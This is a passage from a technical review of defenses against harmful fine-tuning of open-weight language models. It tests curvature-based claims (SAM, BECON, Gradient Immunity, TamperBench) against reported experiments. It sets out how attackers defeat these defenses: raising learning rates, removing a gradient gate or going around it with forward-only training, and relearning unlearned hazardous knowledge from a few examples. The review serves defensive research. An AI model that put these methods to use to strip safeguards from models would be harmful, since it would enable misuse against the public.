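The second part has the same form as BECON's plateau term. Fan and colleagues point out that its derivative contains Hv, where v is the gradient direction, and argue that SAM therefore reduces curvature along v.

The argument is incomplete, because a small gradient is compatible with any curvature. The loss 5,000x² has zero gradient at x = 0 but a curvature of 10,000. The practical algorithm also leaves out the second derivatives. SAM can still favor low curvature, because near a minimum a step of length ρ in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λρ², a term the first-order formula omits.

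The experiments used Zephyr-7B and the same kind of multiple-choice questions about biological weapons as the attacks on Llama. Unlearning effectiveness is 1 minus the model's accuracy, so guessing among four options gives about 0.75. Fan and colleagues also tried direct penalties on the gradient norm and on curvature, measured as the change in the gradient along v.

| Method | Before attack | 20 examples, 1 pass | 60 examples, 1 pass | 20 examples, 3 passes |
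|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| NPO with curvature penalty | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| NPO with gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

SAM gave the best protection in every attack, but it lowered the score on a test of general knowledge by two percentage points. After three passes, the curvature penalty did noticeably better than the gradient penalty, so low curvature may help beyond its effect on the gradient. But the attacks were tiny, and even with SAM, a single pass through 60 examples undid most of the unlearning.

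Fan and colleagues also plot the loss along two random directions, where it looks much smoother after SAM. These plots are weak evidence about an attack, because in a space with seven billion dimensions a random direction is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the one the attacker takes.

Nguyen and colleagues added BECON's terms to NPO and attacked the result on the same model and benchmark. After relearning from 60 examples, effectiveness was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for NPO alone. After three passes, it was 0.74, compared with 0.49. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, NPO alone fell to 0.37 after three passes, so the two sets of attacks differ and BECON's results can't be compared directly with SAM's.

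### Which loss, where and in which direction

One group of researchers reports that high curvature protects a model and another reports that low curvature does, partly because they measure different losses. Fan and colleagues flatten the forgetting loss, while the attacker minimizes a fine-tuning loss. Their derivation assumes that the fine-tuning loss is the negative of the forgetting loss. If so, the two losses have the same gradient norm and the same Hessian singular values everywhere, so flattening one flattens the other.

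NPO does not satisfy this assumption exactly. For a given answer, its loss is log(1 + r^b), where r is the answer's probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and b is a small constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of log r multiplied by b r^b/(1 + r^b), which approaches zero as r falls. With b = 0.0225, the value Nguyen and colleagues use, making a long answer e²⁰⁰ times less likely shrinks this factor about 45-fold. The ordinary fine-tuning loss is −log r plus a constant, so its gradient lacks this factor. The NPO loss can therefore become flat because the model has already forgotten, while the attacker's loss at the same weights remains steep.

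Plateaus and SAM concern the loss near the released weights, where the attack starts. The convergence theorem behind κ requires bounds on the curvature everywhere, and the eventual convergence rate depends on the region around the harmful minimum. A loss surface could be flat at the start and sharply curved further along. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) criticizes guarantees based on flat geometry because they treat fine-tuning updates as random and the geometry as fixed, but real fine-tuning systematically violates the predictions that follow from these assumptions.

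Most of the remaining disagreement is about direction. In a valley that resists an attack, the loss slopes gently along the attacker's route and curves steeply across it. Nguyen and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both try to make the gradient small, which flattens the loss along that route, but they differ on λmax. BECON tries to raise it, while SAM tends to lower it. SpecDef raises λmax without flattening the loss along the route.

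In theory, a high λmax helps the defender when the attacker uses gradient descent with a constant learning rate. For example, if the loss is ½(λx² + y²) and training starts at x = 0.01, y = 10, most of the loss comes from y, and the slope along y is 10 whatever λ is. When λ = 1, a single step with learning rate η = 1 reaches the minimum. When λ = 100, the same learning rate moves x to −0.99 and then farther from the minimum with each step, while η = 0.01 converges but needs about 230 steps to remove 99% of the loss. The gentle slope along y delays the attacker only when λ = 100, because the learning rate must then be small.

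### Larger steps on flat ground

Nguyen and colleagues' tests show how an attacker can respond to a plateau. They repeated the open-weight attack at several learning rates, with five passes each. The harmful score was 1.00 at η = 10⁻⁵, 34.33 at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and 47.93 at 10⁻⁴. Making 50 passes at 10⁻⁵ gave a similar score, 50.21. For Booster, the tenfold higher rate gave 49.07 and the tenfold longer training gave 48.78. An attacker can apparently replace extra steps with a proportionally higher learning rate and get nearly the same result, using a tenth of the compute.

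The effect was already known from earlier defenses. *Antidote* (2024) reports that a large learning rate or many passes over the data easily defeats defenses applied before or during fine-tuning, and that users may need these settings to get good performance on their own tasks. A service provider therefore can't simply forbid them.

A small gradient is even less of an obstacle for Adam, because multiplying every gradient by 0.001 barely changes its early steps. Adam is slowed instead by the distance it has to travel before the harmful loss starts to fall, which would explain why learning rate and number of steps are interchangeable here. A small gradient can still hinder Adam if the noise between batches is much larger than the gradient, because the steps then largely cancel out.

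A defender could respond by using high sharpness to limit the learning rate. BECON's third term is supposed to do this, but the results show no sign of a useful limit. At η = 10⁻³, a hundred times the original rate, the harmful score after five passes was 54.51, higher than after 100 passes at the original rate. By contrast, the score stayed below 6 when attackers fine-tuned the whole model on 100 harmful examples, but those tests used learning rates no higher than η = 10⁻⁵ and at most five passes.

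### Traps

Other researchers try to prevent the attacker from crossing the flat region. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* aims to keep harmful training in a minimum where the harmful loss is still high. Its objective simulates several steps of an attack and penalizes any fall in the harmful loss beyond what would be expected from the local geometry. Simulating several steps addresses a weakness of the plateau term, which accounts for only one.

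Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues argue in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics* (2026) that defenses trained against short simulated attacks fail because real attackers run thousands of updates. They try to make harmful training contractive, so that each update is smaller than the one before. If every update is at most 0.9 times as long as the previous one, the weights move less than ten times the length of the first update, however many updates the attacker runs.

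Contraction of the updates alone does not make a model safe, because updates also shrink during ordinary convergence. On the floor of the valley ½(100x² + y²), with η = 0.01, each update is 0.99 times as long as the last, and the updates still converge to the minimum. To protect the model, the updates must shrink fast enough that fine-tuning stalls before it reaches a harmful solution. Sarker and colleagues also penalize curvature along the directions in which the harmful loss falls, so their method shapes both the updates and the curvature. They report that it withstands long attacks on image classifiers, generative models and language models.

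*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of trap, which makes the model collapse if harmful fine-tuning continues. It is designed to leave the attacker with a broken model and does not rely on slow learning.

### Blocking the gradient

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, went further and tried to set harmful gradients to zero. They insert a fixed layer after the model's last transformer layer. For a hidden state h, written as a row of numbers, the layer outputs

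(hWhᵀ)h

The matrix W projects onto directions in which a set of known harmful examples has no component, so hW = 0 for those examples. Every term in the layer's gradient contains hW or hWᵀ, so no gradient from them reaches earlier layers. The layer changes only the length of h, and a second layer, the inverse adapter, restores it, so the model's answers stay essentially unchanged.

Wherever the inverse adapter exactly restores h, the two layers together compute the identity function, so by the chain rule they leave the gradient unchanged. The gradient vanishes only where hWhᵀ is exactly zero, and there the inverse has no unique value. The practical version therefore adds an explicit rule to the backward pass that discards the gradient whenever ‖hW‖/‖h‖ is below a threshold the developer sets before release.

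Huang and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sets of harmful examples. On one of them, JailbreakBench, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate of the unprotected Llama from 1% to 74%. With the gate, the rate stayed at 1%, and it also did not change in the other five combinations of model and dataset.

The result follows almost directly from the setup. For two of the datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples the developer used to build the gate, and the developer set the threshold to block all of them, so the model received no gradient and did not change. On harmless data, the gate let every example through for two datasets, but on BeaverTails, the hardest, it wrongly blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama. Huang and colleagues also warn that if some harmful examples get past the gate, training on them gradually distorts the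 hidden states the gate relies on.

The gate also has to stay in place. Huang and colleagues assume that the developer protects it, for instance by fusing it with neighboring computations, and they exclude attackers who delete or bypass it. The gate changes only the backward pass, so the model's outputs and loss surface are the same with or without it. With fully open weights, removing the gate is therefore much easier than crossing a real plateau. An attacker could also leave the gate in place and fine-tune with MeZO, a method from Malladi and colleagues that computes updates from forward passes alone and never needs the gradient that the gate discards.

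## Does curvature predict which models resist fine-tuning?

SpecDef and BECON each modify one model and compare it with the original under attack. Such experiments can show that changing a model's curvature changes how fast it trains. But a developer or regulator can use curvature to compare different models only if curvature measured at release ranks them by their resistance.

Ranking models by κ can fail even if a higher κ does slow fine-tuning. Suppose one model has the harmful loss ½(50x² + y²) and starts at (0.1, 10). With η = 1/λmax, gradient descent removes 99% of the loss in 114 steps. Raising the larger eigenvalue to 100 doubles κ and about doubles the number of steps, to 229. But a second model that has this new loss and starts at (1, 1) needs only one step. A ranking by κ would still rate the second model as twice as resistant as the first model was at κ = 50.

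### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs many models, because a worthless measure would still rank two models correctly half the time. Its chance of ranking four correctly is 1 in 24, and its chance with six is 1 in 720. The models should also have different origins, since several defended versions of one Llama model share most of their weights.

To test this, researchers would have to measure curvature before any attack and choose the data, coordinates and eigenvalue cutoff in advance. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) adjusts the Hessian for the size of each parameter to reduce the effect of rescaling. It also reports that curvature at a point and curvature over a finite distance can differ substantially in how much they explain. Although that result concerns generalization, it is a reason to test both.

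The candidate predictors should include curvature in the direction the attacker takes. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* warns that SAM with small batches can lower the Hessian's trace without lowering curvature in the fine-tuning direction. Kalra and colleagues suggest that their critical sharpness measure could show how much a fine-tuning dataset overlaps with what the model has already learned, which is another plausible predictor.

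The test should then fine-tune each model on harmful data with a range of learning rates and optimizers, because several earlier defenses looked strong only at the lowest learning rate. It should measure behavior, such as the number of steps until the model gives usable harmful answers, and count collapsed models separately. Curvature should also predict this outcome better than simpler measures, such as the size of the harmful gradient or the model's harmfulness before the attack.

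No published study appears to meet all these conditions. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of chat models in random directions and recorded the attack success rate, the percentage of 80 harmful prompts that the model did not refuse. The models kept refusing after small moves, then abruptly stopped as the moves grew larger. Peng and colleagues call the region where the models keep refusing a safety basin. Their VISAGE score averages 100 minus the attack success rate over moves of up to half the size of the weights, so a higher score means a safer model.

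Several models were scored, but only two, Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B, were fine-tuned, both with the same training recipe. Llama had the higher score, 85 against 73, and remained slightly safer. After training on 10 harmful examples, the attack success rates on a larger set of 520 prompts were 85.2% for Llama and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100 examples, they were 95.4% and 96.7%. The scores ranked the two models correctly, but both models had lost nearly all their safeguards. Their attack success rates before fine-tuning, about 0.2% and 2.5%, would have predicted the same order.

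VISAGE also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing this prompt from one Mistral model lowered the score from 74 to 21 without changing any weights, and whoever runs an open model chooses the prompt. VISAGE does not measure the Hessian either. If the attack success rate is constant around the released weights, its curvature there is zero, no matter how wide the basin is.

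### The safety loss and the harmful loss

Other researchers use curvature to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. They study a safety loss, which measures how far the model's answers to harmful prompts have moved from the answers it gave at release. At release, this loss and its gradient are both zero. After a small change Δ in the weights, the safety loss is approximately

½ΔᵀFΔ

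where F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, one samples answers from the model, takes the gradient s of each answer's log-probability, and averages the matrices ssᵀ. At the released weights, F is both the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix of this safety loss. A developer who wants refusals to survive fine-tuning needs F to be small in the directions that fine-tuning takes.

Immunization instead targets the harmful loss, which is low when the model complies. In the two-token example from the discussion of BECON, the model begins a compliant answer with probability p and a refusal otherwise. The refusal loss and the harmful loss have the same curvature there, p(1 − p), but very different slopes. At p = 0.001, the slope has size 0.001 for the refusal loss and 0.999 for the harmful loss, in the opposite direction, so the model is almost at a minimum of the refusal loss but far from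 a minimum of the harmful loss.

At this first token, the safety loss and the harmful loss have the same Gauss-Newton matrix, so a defender cannot flatten one and sharpen the other by this measure. On later tokens, the safety loss is computed on a refusal and the harmful loss on a compliant answer, so their curvatures can differ completely. Evidence that a flat safety loss protects refusals is therefore of little use in judging whether a large κ of the harmful loss slows an attacker.

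### A fourth-power law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, a February 2026 paper by Springer and colleagues at Princeton, tries to explain why harmless fine-tuning damages safety. They define a sensitive subspace as the span of the d leading eigenvectors of F, the directions in which small changes do the most damage. In a model with n parameters, a random step has only about d/n of its squared length in this subspace, so fine-tuning that moved the weights randomly would almost never do much harm.

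Their explanation is that the path bends. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at release and H its Hessian. With very small steps, the change in the weights after a short training time t is

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms

where θ* here denotes the released weights. Even if g has no component in the sensitive subspace, Hg may have one. Springer and colleagues call this curvature coupling. The path then enters the subspace at a rate proportional to t², and because the safety loss is quadratic in that movement, the damage grows as t⁴.

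Suppose the safety loss is ½y², the fine-tuning loss is −x − 2xy, and training starts at x = y = 0. The first gradient is (−1, 0), so training initially changes only x, which does not affect safety. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training starts to increase y too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t². The safety loss is then about ½t⁴, so training for twice as long makes it about 16 times as large.

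Springer and colleagues conclude that damage of at least this order is inevitable under three conditions: the safety curvature is concentrated in a few directions, the first gradient has almost no component along them, and the coupling is not negligible. But these conditions do not guarantee it. If the safety loss in the example is changed to ½(y − x²)², F, the fine-tuning path and the coupling stay the same, but the path stays close to the curve y = x², where the safety loss is zero. The damage is only about ½t⁸, which at t = 0.1 is 10,000 times less than the law predicts. The error term in the proof can grow as t³, which is larger than the t⁴ term for small t.

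The theory also assumes that the released model gives exactly the ideal distribution of answers and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. If the first gradient has even a small component in the sensitive subspace, the damage initially grows in proportion to t².

The experiments tested neither the fourth power nor the coupling. Springer and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of F for each module, using gradients from 100 safe answers, and found that they fell steeply. Because 100 gradients can give each matrix at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, only the decline among those is informative.

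They also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the resulting weight changes. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that did not. It failed to identify one damaging dataset, a set of 100 ordinary instructions selected for their gradients. After training on that set, both models scored about 3.7 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harmfulness.

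The overlap score requires the weights of an already fine-tuned model, so it can replace the safety evaluation but not the fine-tuning. It also compares datasets on one model rather than the resistance of different models. The coupling would be a real prediction because it depends only on the released weights and the fine-tuning data. A direct test seems feasible, since the coupling requires only one Hessian-vector product, Hg, and the products of Hg with the safety gradients, though Springer and colleagues call the necessary curvature computation computationally prohibitive.

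### Sharpness after safety training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose that models keep their internal signs of a harmful request after benign fine-tuning but no longer route them to a refusal. Their theory gives a lower bound on the safety loss after a small weight change Δ:

safety loss ≥ ½λ_d‖PΔ‖² − C‖Δ‖³

Here P projects onto the d sharpest directions, λ_d is the smallest eigenvalue among them, and C is a constant. So damage depends on both how sharp these directions are and how far fine-tuning moves along them.

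The experiments support this point. Extra safety training lowered the sharpness of the safety loss about a hundredfold in most layers. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned models on 100 harmless instructions, using ordinary training of all weights, LoRA, or ASAM, a variant of SAM that adapts to the size of the weights. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | All weights | ASAM | LoRA |
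|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 63.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 42.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 32.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 24.5 | 2.5 |

With ordinary training, the extra safety examples reduced the final rate on Llama by 16 points and slightly increased it on Qwen. A much flatter safety loss at release did not reliably make refusals last through fine-tuning. LoRA and ASAM helped more, but whoever fine-tunes the model has to choose to use them, and their protection mostly weakened with 5,000 harmless examples.

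After benign fine-tuning, the sharpness in one module of Llama's last layer rose 11.2-fold. Guo and colleagues see this rise as the cause of the fragility, but weaker refusals could have caused the rise instead. They computed F from fixed refusal answers instead of samples from the model. In the two-token example, this makes the measured sharpness proportional to p², where p is the probability of complying. If safety training reduced p tenfold, the measured sharpness would fall a hundredfold, even if the weights still affected the scores just as strongly. If fine-tuning then increased p about 3.3-fold, the measured sharpness would rise 11.2-fold.

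In a test of the last layer's role, copying its output from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the difference in the models' preference for refusing. This result was almost guaranteed, because a model computes its next-token scores directly from that output. After the attack with 100 examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero, which is better evidence that the knowledge behind refusals survives.

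### How little the loss surface changed

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on harmful text instead of on refusals, which brings their work closer to immunization. They moved the weights of Llama-3-8B in two directions, computed the loss on 32 examples at each point of a 20 × 20 grid, and mapped the curvature. They compared the maps from before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The map for harmful text changed by 1.46%, and the map for general text by 20.37%. With LoRA, the changes were 12.79% for harmful text and 71.98% for general text.

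These percentages are 100% minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, so they would be zero even if every curvature were multiplied by ten or reversed in sign. The small figure therefore shows that the pattern of curvature survived in a two-dimensional slice, but sharpness, κ and the speed of harmful learning could still have changed. Such fine-tuning can also change behavior a great deal. On the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.4% to 25.5%.

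Bach and colleagues then used curvature to repair the model. They approximated the inverse Hessian of the loss on mostly harmless data and used it to find a weight change that made harmful text less likely with little loss of performance on the new task. The share of harmful responses fell to 3.0%. The approximation covered only the LoRA weights and took about seven minutes per round on one high-end GPU. A curvature estimate can evidently improve an update even if it is too rough to measure κ.

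On Qwen2.5-7B, the repair also raised the VISAGE score from 21 to 56. Bach and colleagues did not then subject the repaired model to harmful fine-tuning, so they did not test whether a higher score means greater resistance.

### TamperBench as a yardstick

Curvature is an indirect way to assess resistance. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance directly by attacking models and judging their answers. The University of Waterloo's announcement about 21 open-weight models is based on this benchmark. It combines nine threats: six forms of harmful fine-tuning, two of harmless fine-tuning and one attack on the model's internal representations.

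For each fine-tuning threat and model, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%, since a broken model is little use to an attacker. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether an answer complies and how specific and convincing it is.

The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every model. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR lowered the worst-case score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but it also reduced the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In a separate comparison of seven defenses on three models, none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's usefulness.

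Some defenses helped against a deliberately weakened attack. With settings tuned for that attack, Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but under the strong version of the same attack every configuration scored at least 0.82. A ranking based on the weak attack would therefore have overstated Booster's effectiveness.

Small models can look resistant to harmful fine-tuning because they are less capable. Under malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base. The two models refused at similar rates, but the smaller model's harmful answers were less specific and convincing. A study that correlated κ with these scores across model sizes might therefore find a relationship that reflects only capability.

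The available measures differ in what they require and what they can miss:

| Measure | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the harmful loss | Harmful data and repeated Hessian-vector products | Flat directions, the starting point, the optimizer |
| κ of the harmful loss | Harmful data, a cutoff and far more products and memory | The starting point, the optimizer, the eigenvalues in between |
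| VISAGE | Answers from about 60 perturbed copies of the model | The direction in which an attacker moves the weights |
| Overlap score | Safety data and an already fine-tuned model | Damage from LoRA, differences between models |
| TamperBench | 320 fine-tuning runs per model, plus the representation attack | Attacks outside its suite, longer attacks, the reason a model resists |

κ is not clearly the cheaper option. Resolving a κ of about 1.4 million takes 1,200 Lanczos steps. With two gradients per step, that is 2.4 million single-example gradients on a set of 1,000 examples, besides the memory. If all 320 TamperBench runs for one model used the longest setting, they would process about 5.2 million examples. Most runs are shorter, so the training costs may be similar, although TamperBench also has to generate and judge answers.

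Hossain and colleagues measure how harmful a model can become, while κ is supposed to predict how quickly it becomes harmful. Two models could both reach 0.88 even if one needed ten times as many steps. Their benchmark also tests robust refusal rather than the removal of dangerous knowledge, and the main experiments use a single optimizer.

Still, TamperBench supplies much of what a fair test needs. Its attacks vary in length and learning rate, so researchers could extend it to record the shortest attack that makes each model harmful without making it useless, then check whether curvature measured beforehand predicts the length of that attack. The final harmfulness scores of undefended models of similar size would be a poor target because their spread is only 0.04.
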